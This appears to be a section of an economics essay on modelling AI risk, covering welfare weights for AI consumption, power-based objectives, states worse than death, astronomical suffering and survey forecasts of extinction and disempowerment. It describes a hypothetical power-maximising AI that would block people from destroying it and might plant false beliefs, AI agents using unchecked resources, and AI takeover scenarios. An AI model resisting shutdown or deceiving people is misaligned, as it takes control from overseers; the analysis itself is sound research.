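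In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) also prefer minimum standards to maximising a single quantity. They argue that the economy should aim to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits, and that developers should favour autonomy-enhancing AI tools over AI agents.

### Counting the AI's own consumption

If AI takes control from humans, a planner may also have to decide whether the AI's own gains count. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, include this choice in a model where AI agents can do far more work than people can check. Some of the unchecked work uses up resources without doing what people intended. Its amount is

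X = (1 − τ)(1 − s) · A,

where A is the total work of AI agents, s is the share that people can check, and τ measures how closely the agents follow human intentions. If s is 60% and τ is 0.75, X is 10% of all AI work. These resources are no longer available for human consumption or investment.

Total welfare in the model is the discounted sum of

U(C) + λ · V(X),

where C is human consumption, V is the value of the AI's resource use to the AI itself, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Catalini and colleagues call λ = 0 the "parasite" view, because everything the AI takes for itself is then a waste. On the "successor" view, λ = 1, AIs are humanity's descendants and their consumption counts fully. Even a complete collapse of human consumption would then be acceptable if the AIs gained enough.

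Suppose AI reduces human utility from 6.9 to 5 and the value to the AI is 4. The change is an improvement if λ, the weight on the AI's value, is above about 0.48, and a loss if λ is below that. People who agreed on every fact about the economy could therefore disagree about whether the change was a catastrophe.

This λ combines the factual question of whether an AI has welfare with the moral question of how much that welfare should count. An AI may use electricity for pointless financial trades without having any experiences that could go well or badly, but setting λ at 1 would still count its resource use as welfare. Separate estimates of whether the AI has welfare and how much weight it should get would be clearer.

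Catalini and colleagues want people to stay in control, and they recommend technology that would help people check AI's work. But their welfare function gives human influence no value of its own. If λ is zero and AI uses few resources for itself, a rich humanity scores just as well whether or not it makes any decisions.

### An AI that maximises human power

Another proposal is based on power and gives consumption no separate value. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, draw on Sen and define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. An AI using their measure would need a model of how people behave when they pursue different goals, but it would not need to know what anyone actually wants.

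The AI first estimates a person's chance of achieving each possible goal, with a discount for delay. It then squares these chances, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm of the total. Heitzig and Potham favour squaring because it gives more weight to goals that people can achieve reliably. Someone who can achieve any one of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power. If each goal has only a 50% chance of success, the figure falls to 1 bit.

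The AI then combines everyone's power in a way that strongly favours the least powerful. In the simplest version, the total is

P = −log₂(sum of 2^(−I)),

where I is each person's power in bits. Two people with 3 bits each give a total of 2. If one has 6 bits and the other none, the total is about zero. A dictator's extra power could therefore never make up for everyone else's loss. Finally, the AI adds up these totals over time, with extra weight on periods when people have little power.

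Heitzig and Potham work out how such an AI would behave in simple situations. It would ask people to confirm some orders and avoid offering them more choices than they could handle. It would usually let people pause it, but would probably stop them from destroying it, because they would then lose its help permanently. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them cooperate.

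The last two kinds of behaviour show how measured power could rise while people lost control of the AI. The formula for individual power gives every goal equal weight. If a person could achieve 1,024 goals and lost only the ability to replace the AI, their power would fall from 10 bits to 9.9986. The loss would be larger if it put many other goals out of reach, but a modeller who cares especially about self-government would have to give it extra weight.

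Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the measure with real people and call for independent attempts to find its flaws. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed an earlier version. In both versions, the AI maximises the measure "softly", meaning it favours actions with higher scores but does not always choose the highest. This is partly a safeguard against mistakes in the measure. To use the measure in a growth model, someone would still have to decide how much consumption a bit of power is worth.

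### Is power only a means?

People may value power mainly because it brings them better government. *Democracy in Decline*, a study of countries that turned from democracy to autocracy, found that income per person fell by about 1.5% on average, and by 4% to 6% after two decades. The erosion of free and fair elections explained most of the loss. A consumption-based model can already include this effect, so adding it to L would count it twice.

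But the effect is tiny compared with the sums people wanted in the surveys. Both surveys also specified the income and health care in each imaginary society, and the 2026 survey also specified safety, so respondents had less reason to value elections for improving these conditions. They may still have assumed that elections would bring other benefits, such as fairer courts.

Even if power is only a means, losing it could cancel the gain from AI. Suppose people consume ten times today's amount but cannot correct the AI if it begins to neglect them. Neglect would permanently cut their consumption to half of today's level and their utility to 5. At Jones's combined discount rate of 2%, an annual risk of neglect of about 1.8% brings average utility back down to 6. In this case, the modeller should leave L at zero and include the risk that prosperity will not last.

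### What if people come to accept it?

People born into an AI-run society might not miss a power they had never had. They could be satisfied with their lives and might ask for little or no compensation, so an equivalent-income calculation based on their preferences would show almost no loss. Under the capability approach, there would still be a loss, because they could not change how their society works.

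Sen and others have long warned that oppressed people may learn to want only what they can get. The low value Chinese respondents placed on elections might be an example, since they have never had free national elections. It might also reflect a considered preference for other things, and the survey does not show which explanation is right. This problem is more serious with AI than with most rulers, because an AI that influences people's beliefs could help produce the contentment that seems to justify its power.

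Today's preferences are a reasonable guide for people deciding what to risk for themselves, but a weaker one for later generations, whose values may change for good reasons. A modeller could report results under both today's preferences and those that later generations might hold. If the results lead to different decisions, choosing between them requires an ethical judgement that survey data cannot replace.

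### Could an AI-run society be better?

A humane AI might govern better than people do, by preventing wars, treating minorities fairly and making fewer mistakes than elected politicians. The formula still allows for this after L is added, since a large enough improvement in people's lives can outweigh the loss. The table of break-even losses shows that halving mortality would be enough to outweigh it for the median respondent in each of the eight countries.

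Many people also have little political power to lose. Someone living under a dictatorship might gain from a kinder ruler, whether human or artificial. But permanent disempowerment would take away their chance of governing themselves. A complete comparison would include both that lost chance and the power that citizens of democracies have now.

### Can the modeller choose the answer?

With γ = 2 and 10% growth, raising L from 0.3 to 0.4 reverses the decision about AI. A modeller could therefore choose L to support a conclusion already reached. Jones and Klenow cite a related criticism by the economist Martin Ravallion, who objects to "mashup indices" that combine different aspects of welfare with arbitrary weights.

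Leaving the term out has the same effect as setting L at zero. Zero is harder to defend than a positive value, because the median respondent wanted compensation in every country that Adserà and colleagues surveyed. At the other extreme, an L of 6 would make powerlessness at today's consumption as bad as death, and it is far above any of the survey estimates.

A modeller can also report the break-even L instead of choosing a value, much as Jones reports a cutoff instead of guessing the risk of extinction. For 10% growth with γ = 2, readers would then decide whether they would give up a quarter of their consumption to keep a say in their society's future.

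## Is death the worst outcome a model should allow?

In Jones's formula for γ = 2, a loss from powerlessness (L) of more than 6 would leave the average American worse off than dead. The two-outcome models set the value of death at zero and keep everyone who survives above it, so they never include an outcome worse than death.

### Why death can be zero

Jones calls setting the utility of death to zero a "free normalization", and the choice is harmless in itself. Utility can be measured from any zero point, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose the planner in the γ = 2 example adds 7 to the yearly utility of every outcome, including death. Total welfare then rises by 350 in each case, from 325 to 675 without AI, from 341.7 to 691.7 with AI, and from 0 to 350 after extinction, so the extinction cutoff is still 4.9%.

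The modeler has to choose how far above death to place life. Without the constant ū, every life would count as worse than death when γ is above 1, so Jones sets ū to 7 for γ = 2. If he had set it to 14 and left death at zero, the cutoff would have been 2.4%, because people would have more than twice as much to lose and the same amount to gain.

Zero utility is also different from zero consumption. When γ is 1 or more, utility in the formula falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so setting consumption to zero after extinction would make extinction infinitely bad. This helps explain why Chen considers it cleaner to leave consumption after extinction undefined.

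Most economic data cannot show how much people prefer being alive to being dead. Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* explains that people's investments show how quickly extra money loses value to them, and their savings show how that value changes over time. Adding a constant to the utility of being alive would change neither. Only choices that affect the risk of dying can show the size of this preference, which is why Jones relies on what people pay for safety.

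But people may pay for safety because they fear a painful death or have others who depend on them, not only because they enjoy life. Trammell applied his method to estimates of what young American men would pay to avoid fatal risks. The method implied that the utility of their lives more than tripled between 1950 and 1980, while a conventional calculation from consumption gave a rise of 29%. One explanation he considers is that people came to see death as worse, for example because they stopped believing in Heaven. If so, part of the value that Jones puts on a year of life reflects beliefs about death.

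### The income at which life stops being worth living

The zero point is the level of consumption at which a model rates being alive as no better than being dead. In Jones's framework, it follows from γ and the value of a year of life, v. If c₀ is today's consumption and z is the zero point, then

(c₀/z)^(γ−1) = 1 + (γ − 1) · v,

or c₀/z = e^v for log utility. The next table sets v at 6 and c₀ at $40,000, as Jones does. He did not publish these zero points. The last column gives the cutoff for 10% growth with unchanged mortality.

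| Risk aversion (γ) | Zero point per year | Zero point per day | Extinction cutoff (δ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0.27 | 36% |
| 1.25 | $1,000 | $2.80 | 17% |
| 2 | $5,700 | $16 | 4.9% |
| 3 | $11,100 | $30 | 1.9% |

Many people consume less than either of the last two zero points. The World Bank estimates that almost half the world's population lives on less than $8.30 a day, or about $3,000 a year. With γ = 2, someone at that level has a utility of about −6, as far below death as the average American's is above it.

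Poor people do not behave as if this were true. They work hard to stay alive and keep their children alive. In a 2019 survey by the research organisation IDinsight, low-income people in Ghana and Kenya were willing to pay for small reductions in their risk of death, whereas the formula implies that they would pay to increase it.

The calibration is therefore wrong for low incomes, probably because Jones fits the whole curve to one point, the American average. This error does not undermine his cutoffs, because consumption in his models never falls below today's level and he can calculate the cutoffs from v without knowing the zero point. It becomes a problem when someone applies the same curve to poor countries or to an impoverished future.

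One remedy is to choose a lower γ. Setting it to 1.25 puts the zero point close to the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, but raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 17%. If γ is below about 0.83, there is no zero point. With γ = 0.5, which is inside the range Lashkari defended, a person who consumed nothing would still have two thirds of the average American's utility, and that is as hard to believe as the negative values for the poor.

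The other remedy is to use a lower γ for poor people than for rich people. Poor people's lives would then be worth living in the model, and Jones's 4.9% could stay the same. Evidence from Americans of average income cannot show which remedy is right.

### Subsistence at 85 cents a year

A badly placed zero point does more damage in *The Economics of p(doom)*, because Growiec and Prettner choose it first and let the value of life follow. Their utility formula is

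u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

which equals zero when C is 1. They describe this as a minimum subsistence level and assume that consumption never falls below it, so by assumption no living person is worse off than dead.

With γ = 2, AI-driven growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of only 0.00115%, or about 1 in 87,000. This cutoff depends on R, the ratio of today's consumption to subsistence. Growiec and Prettner say that they start from "today's consumption level" but give no figure. With their growth rate of 1.75% without AI, the formula for the cutoff works out to

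18.02 / (33.33 · R − 3.03).

It gives their result if R is about 47,000. The same R reproduces their cutoffs of 0.28% for γ = 1.5 and 45% for log utility, so they very probably used it. If people consume $40,000 a year today, subsistence would then cost 85 cents a year.

The table shows how the cutoffs change if the zero point is higher. The ratio of 47,000 and the last two columns are new calculations, not Growiec and Prettner's published results. The middle column sets the zero point at $1,000 a year, which Trammell takes as the least that makes a life worth living and considers conservative for his purpose. The last column uses the zero point at which a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's calibration.

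| Risk aversion (γ) | Zero point of $0.85 | Zero point of $1,000 | Zero point that makes v equal 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 69% | 59% ($100) |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9.9% | 16% ($2,500) |
| 2 | 0.00115% | 1.4% | 7.8% ($5,700) |

For γ = 2, changing R from 47,000 to 7 raises the cutoff from about 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 13. For γ = 1.5, the baseline value, the same change means that a planner who would have refused even a 1% risk of extinction would accept 10%. With log utility, the zero point matters much less, because the formula uses the logarithm of R.

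With γ = 2, a zero point of 85 cents also implies that a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $1.9 billion. The evidence Jones uses puts it at around $250,000.

Growiec and Prettner also find that, with γ above 1, society should give up almost all its consumption to avoid extinction. That result depends partly on the zero point too. Suppose γ is 2, consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, and there is a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With R at 47,000, people would pay 99.98% of their consumption forever to remove the risk, because they could live on the remaining $8.50 a year and still have 90% of the maximum utility. With R at 7, they would pay 37.5%, or 88% in the scenario with 30% growth, since growth would soon make up for the sacrifice.

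Humanity's survival arguably deserves a higher value than Jones gives it. Growiec and Prettner point out that people may accept a risk to their own lives more readily than a risk to everyone, because their children can outlive them. This would justify adding a separate value for humanity's survival, but it does not make it plausible that someone can live on 85 cents a year.

### Letting welfare fall below zero

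Growiec and Prettner suggest that an AI might expect negative utility in the future and switch itself off. But their assumption about subsistence keeps negative welfare out of the calculations, even for the people in their dystopia. Trammell and Aschenbrenner exclude negative welfare by definition, since no catastrophe in their model is worse than a complete loss of welfare.

The three-outcome rule can already include outcomes worse than death. If relative welfare (w) is −1, the outcome is as far below death as shared prosperity is above it, so it counts twice as much as extinction. A 2.45% chance of it is enough by itself to reach a cutoff of 4.9%.

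Relative welfare also depends on how long people live in such a state. At Jones's combined discount rate of 2%, if humanity spends ten years at −1 and then dies out, the outcome counts as 1.18 extinctions. If the suffering lasts a century, the outcome counts as 1.86.

Consumption cannot determine w, because a well-fed prisoner who is tortured every day would score as high as an equally well-fed free person. The formula can produce very negative values, but it gives them to very poor people rather than to the prisoner. With γ = 2, a free person who lives on $400 a year has a utility of −93. If everyone lived like that, the formula would treat the outcome as worse than 14 extinctions.

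### How health economists measure states worse than death

Health economists have measured states worse than death for decades, because hospitals and governments need to compare treatments that prolong life with treatments that improve it. Many use EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and discomfort, and anxiety and depression. Weights turn the answers into one number, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead.

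The weights often come from time trade-off interviews. An interviewer asks someone to imagine ten years in poor health and say how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is six years, that state of health has a weight of 0.6.

Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state. In the older British method, the interviewer then offered them a choice between immediate death and a shorter time in that state followed by x years of full health, with ten years in total. If they found the two equally good, the value of the state was

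−x / (10 − x).

For example, someone who needs five years of full health to make up for five years in the state gives it a value of −1. Someone who needs nine years and nine months to make up for three months gives it −39.

A few answers like −39 could outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones in an average, so researchers rescaled the negative values to −x/10, which cannot fall below −1. In *Modeling Valuations for EuroQol Health States* (1997), the health economist Paul Dolan used this scale to analyse interviews with about 3,000 people in Britain. The worst state, with extreme problems in all five areas, had a value of −0.594, and about a third of all possible states were worse than death.

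A newer method adds ten years of full health before the ten years in the bad state. The interviewer asks how many years of full health alone would be as good as all twenty. If someone would give up all ten good years to avoid the bad ones, the method assigns the state a value of −1 and cannot show whether they think it is even worse. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin and colleagues, 2018) used this approach for England with a more detailed questionnaire and found a value of −0.285 for the worst state, with only about 5% of states worse than death. England's health technology agency, NICE, declined to adopt these weights after reviewers questioned the quality of the data.

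The next table converts these values into extinctions. It treats a year of full health as equal to a year of shared prosperity, which is only a rough match.

| Relative welfare (w) | Where the value comes from | Counts as | Probability that uses up a 4.9% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.285 | Worst state, England 2018 | 1.3 extinctions | 3.8% |
| −0.594 | Worst state, Britain 1997 | 1.6 extinctions | 3.1% |
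| −1 | Floor of both scales | 2 extinctions | 2.45% |
| −39 | Lowest answer before rescaling | 40 extinctions | 0.12% |

A modeller should not treat −1 as the worst that life can be, because the difference between 2 and 40 extinctions comes from a statistical convention. The convention also matters when only some people suffer. If 1% of people live in the worst state and everyone else prospers, average relative welfare is 0.98 when the worst state is valued at −1 and 0.60 when it is valued at −39.

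Researchers also disagree about whom to ask. Members of the public have to imagine most of these states, and people who live with an illness or disability usually rate it higher than the public does. Still, Rubin and colleagues (2016) interviewed 180 patients for *States Worse Than Death Among Hospitalized Patients With Serious Illnesses*, and more than half rated incontinence as at least as bad as death. The same was true of dependence on a breathing machine.

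Answers can also depend on how long the state lasts. Sutherland and colleagues found in 1982 that some people would accept a bad state for a few months but would rather die than endure it for years. A value based on a question about ten years in a state might therefore be too high for a state that never ends. But people can adapt to hardships they expected to find unbearable.

### Risks of astronomical suffering

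The lowest values in health economics describe one person's life, but a small group of researchers, many of them at what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, study futures in which vast numbers of beings suffer. In a 2017 talk, Max Daniel, who then worked there, defined risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks, as risks of suffering that would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor had argued in an earlier essay, *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), that people who care about the long-term future had neglected these risks.

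The researcher Tobias Baumann sorts s-risks by cause. Suffering can be a side effect of something useful, as when an AI runs huge numbers of simulations whose inhabitants have feelings. Someone can inflict it on purpose, out of cruelty or to carry out a threat. It can also arise in nature, for example if humans spread wild animals to other planets.

Some s-risks could come from AI that is almost aligned. An AI with no interest in people has little reason to keep them alive in misery, but one that represents human values in detail could cause much more suffering if it got a crucial detail wrong. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) describe a small example in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. A coding error at OpenAI reversed the sign of a language model's reward, and the researchers were asleep while the model trained. It learned to write the sexually explicit text that human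 raters had been told to mark lowest.

Yudkowsky calls fates worse than death "hyperexistential" risks, and argues that developers should choose designs in which no small error could lead to such a fate. This could mean leaving some human values out of an AI's goals. A model in which extinction is the worst outcome leaves out the benefit of that precaution.

### Are these futures too unlikely to matter?

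A common reply is that s-risks are too improbable to affect the decision. Several unlikely things would have to happen together: AI would have to become extremely powerful, create or keep beings that can suffer, and be impossible to stop. Deliberate cruelty on that scale also seems a strange goal for an AI to acquire.

Large-scale suffering can happen without cruelty. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, and many of these animals live in cramped industrial farms because that makes meat cheaper. Digital minds could suffer similarly in an AI economy if they were useful and had no power. How likely this is depends partly on whether such minds can have feelings, which nobody knows.

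An outcome whose harm has no limit also can't be dismissed just because it is unlikely. Suppose a future contains a thousand suffering digital minds for every prosperous human, each with a welfare of −1. Relative welfare is −999, so the outcome counts as 1,000 extinctions. A 1 in 20,000 chance of it is then as bad as a 5% chance of extinction, which exceeds a cutoff of 4.9%. With a million such minds for every human, a chance of 1 in 20 million is enough.

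### No agreed scale

These numbers depend on how happiness is weighed against suffering, and people disagree about that. Some philosophers think that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. On their view, w has no lower limit, and any real chance of an s-risk outweighs all the benefits of AI. Others give happiness and suffering equal weight, and they can object that the example counts digital minds only in outcomes where they suffer. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in a 2012 essay, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, that advanced technology could probably produce either one for about the same energy.

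If a good future also contained a thousand flourishing minds for every human, the benefit of AI would be about a thousand times larger. The bad future would then have a relative welfare of about −1, and the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 99.9%. A planner who gave both kinds of mind equal weight would accept almost a 50% chance of astronomical suffering in return for the chance of equally vast happiness. Many people would refuse that gamble, which suggests that they give suffering more weight or do not value creating happy minds. Adding digital minds to a model can support either extreme caution or extreme risk-taking.

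### When a tiny probability decides everything

Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" to describe how tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes can dominate expected value. In a growth model, one speculative scenario could outweigh everything known about consumption, mortality and extinction, even though no evidence could establish whether its probability is 1 in a million or 1 in a billion.

A modeller could limit how much the worst outcomes count by setting a floor for w, as health economists do. With a floor of −1, no outcome counts as worse than two extinctions, and a 1-in-a-million risk hardly matters. But the planner would then treat a thousand suffering beings and a trillion as equally bad if both cases reached the floor.

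Another option is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, which the philosopher Bradley Monton defends in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). The result then depends on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes. With a threshold of 1 in a million, the model would ignore ten different s-risks that each have a probability of 1 in 2 million, although together they have a probability of 1 in 200,000.

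Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) that the alternatives to fanaticism have even stranger consequences. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas are less conclusive in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They show that a theory must let tiny probabilities dominate, refuse small increases in risk even for enormous gains, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

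The problem is less severe when extreme outcomes can happen whether or not society develops AI. If the chance of the same astronomical suffering is 1 in 20,000 either way, it cancels out, and the planner can decide based on more ordinary outcomes. It is also uncertain whether AI would raise or lower that chance. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argue that superintelligence could cause such a future or prevent one that would otherwise have happened. A modeller who adds an extreme outcome only to the future with AI therefore largely settles by assumption whether society should develop it.

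## How probable are the outcomes left out?

Most of the examples so far used invented probabilities for the omitted outcomes. Researchers have asked AI scientists, economists and skilled forecasters about some of these outcomes. Nobody designed the questions to supply inputs for a growth model, so their exact wording matters as much as the answers.

### What the 5% figure measures

The best-known estimates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

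| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the second probability should not be higher than the first, but its median was twice as high. Respondents saw a randomly chosen version of the question, so the wording probably explains the difference.

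All three versions combine extinction with disempowerment. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the organisers wanted to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. She acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments, which is some evidence that the share is low. She also warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but the results were not yet available when she wrote the *FAQ*.

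### When the combined answer becomes an extinction risk

In his paper on safety spending, Jones cites the medians of 5% and 10% as estimates of existential risk. But his model treats that risk as the probability of extinction, even though the survey's question also covered outcomes in which people survive.

Jones uses a baseline risk of 1% over about ten years and tests values of up to 10%, rather than using the survey's figures directly. The mismatch matters more for readers who compare the survey with his extinction cutoffs. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff is 4.9%. If the survey's whole 5% is extinction, the risk is just above the cutoff and AI is too dangerous to develop. If half of the 5% is survivable at a relative welfare of 0.8, the equivalent extinction risk is 3% and AI is worth developing. If those survivors' relative welfare is −0.5, the equivalent risk is 6.25% and AI is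 again too dangerous. The survey had no question about how well survivors would live, so its results can't show which case is closest.

The combined question is still in use. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered it. Their answers are weak evidence about the risk because their training text probably included the earlier surveys.

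### Outcomes between very good and very bad

Grace and her colleagues also asked about the long-run effect on humanity of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The median was 10% for extremely good outcomes and 5% for extremely bad ones. Most respondents were very uncertain, with 64% giving some probability to both extremes. Although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

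Grace and colleagues report that in a similar survey of 524 AI researchers in 2019, the median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 27% for good on balance, 16% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 2% for extremely bad. The middle categories are the most relevant here because they could contain many of the futures that two-outcome models omit.

These figures can be useful even without a value for relative welfare (w). If AI's effect is neutral or bad, people are no better off than they would have been without it, so w is at most 1 − δ*. Putting this into the three-outcome rule shows that a probability q of such outcomes lowers the acceptable extinction risk to

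δ*(1 − q)

or less. Using the 2019 medians, q is 26% and a cutoff of 4.9% falls to at most 3.6%. This is only a rough guide, partly because the five medians add up to 75% instead of 100%.

The 2023 survey also asked about eleven specific dangers, but only how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from 73% of respondents, and AI making economic inequality worse drew it from 71%. Two scenarios closer to disempowerment, in which automation leaves most people economically powerless or AI with the wrong goals reduces people's role in decisions, ranked near the bottom. Respondents may have rated a danger by its likelihood, its severity, or both, so these percentages cannot be turned into probabilities.

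### Catastrophe and extinction as separate questions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict major risks, asked about partial catastrophes more directly in a 2022 tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term predictions. *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a blog post about the results, defines a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as no more than 5,000 people left alive.

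The table's figures for 2022 are medians from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. The newer figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of the institute's expert panel in May and June 2026. The last column is a new calculation. Its lower figure assumes every partial catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity, and its upper figure assumes each kills almost everyone. Both assume any survivors then enjoy full prosperity.

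| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 | Extinction-equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% | 0.38% | 0.6% to 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 12% | 3% | 3.9% to 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 2% | Not reported | 0.2% to 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | Not reported | 1% to 10% |

The superforecasters' total stays below 4.9% no matter how deadly the partial catastrophes are. The AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction is also below 4.9%, but their total rises above 4.9% if partial catastrophes kill more than about 21% of humanity on average. So leaving out partial catastrophes could reverse the decision for a planner who trusts the experts, but not for one who trusts the superforecasters.

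The 2026 forecasts for a world with rapid progress match Jones's model better, because his δ is the risk if society develops transformative AI. "Rapid" means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. But the difference between 2% and 10% may not measure the danger that faster progress adds, since a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways.

The same panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Its median estimates for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by then were 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. A full model of severity needs estimates at many more points between 50 deaths and 800 million deaths.

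### Losing control over a longer period

None of these studies gives a separate forecast for permanent disempowerment. The closest evidence is in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in 2023 because they disagreed about AI. Half of them, mostly superforecasters, gave a median probability of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The other half, all specialists worried about AI, gave a median of 20%.

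The sceptics and the worried group disagreed much less about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. The sceptics' median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045.

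The importance of the sceptics' 30% depends on the discount rate. If the harm is as bad as extinction and equally likely to begin at any time in the next thousand years, the 30% is equivalent to an immediate risk of only 1.5% at Jones's combined rate of 2%. Without discounting, most of the 30% would remain.

The dates do not show whether either group expects a bad future. AI could serve people well while being the main force in the world, and people might later regain control. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly notes that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's ideas of which futures are good or bad.

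### Authoritarian rule

The 2026 panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The median expert expected little change overall, but gave a roughly 25% chance that two or more of the other eight would also be authoritarian if AI progress was rapid.

This forecast is about democratic decline rather than authoritarian entrenchment, since a country that is authoritarian in 2040 might hold free elections in 2050. The forecast also covers only a few countries. If the two were the United States and Germany, about 5% of the world's people would be affected. Even if both regimes were permanent and halved the value of life there, a 25% chance of this would be about as bad as a 0.6% chance of global extinction.

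In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure for a broader danger. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, showing them one another's anonymous answers so that they could reconsider. The experts gave an 18% chance that "power centralization" would cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no new precautions, and an 11% chance if they took practical, cost-effective ones.

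The experts' 18% is hard to interpret because an outcome counts as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". If the experts had a million deaths in mind, 18% is equivalent to an extinction risk of about 0.002%. If they meant a permanent worldwide regime under which life is worth half as much as in shared prosperity, it is equivalent to an extinction risk of 9%, about 4,000 times as high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally severe and that experts may have imagined different kinds of harm.

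Caplan's 5% guess for a lasting totalitarian world government is still the closest to the kind of estimate a model needs, because it specifies worldwide rule and a minimum duration. But it is one economist's guess from 2008, and it covers every cause over a thousand years.

### Concentrated wealth

Forecasts of inequality are more precise, but they describe a much milder change than the examples of extreme concentration. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, along with other groups, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance. If it happens, their median forecast is that the richest tenth of Americans will own 75% of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050, up from 71.2% in 2025 (Wladawsky-Berger 2026).

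The economists also expect the economy to grow by 3.5% a year in 2050 in this scenario. If total wealth grew at that rate from 2025, the poorer 90% would own about 64% more in 2050 than they do now, despite their smaller share. If the shares did not change and wealth grew by 2.5% a year, the economists' forecast when they don't assume rapid progress, the poorer 90% would own 85% more. So most people could be wealthier than today but less wealthy than they would have been without rapid AI progress.

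The same forecasts suggest that the models may overstate how much prosperity AI would bring. Even with rapid progress, the economists' typical 80% range for growth in 2050 is 1% to 7%, which is below Jones's 10%. If AI raised growth in his γ = 2 case to 3.5% instead of 10%, the extinction cutoff would be about 2% instead of 4.9%. Safe AI that brings only modest growth is therefore another outcome worth including, and economists seem to consider it quite likely.

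### How far to trust the numbers

Small changes in a question can produce very different answers. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. AI Impacts describes an experiment from the 2022 tournament project in which some respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers as odds. Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of other respondents. Grace doubts that this effect is widespread, because it has appeared only once and researchers who have thought more about AI give estimates that are similar to other researchers' or slightly higher.

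Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that the survey's framing encourages extreme answers. People who fear AI may also be more likely to respond, and only 15% of the researchers contacted took part in 2023. But respondents who had thought little about the subject had the same 5% median as the whole group, so a few very worried people cannot explain that median.

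The choice of respondents can matter more in other settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% from a Harvard audience asked a slightly altered version of the first question. Discussion does not reliably reduce disagreement between groups. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of debate in the 2022 tournament barely changed either side's views.

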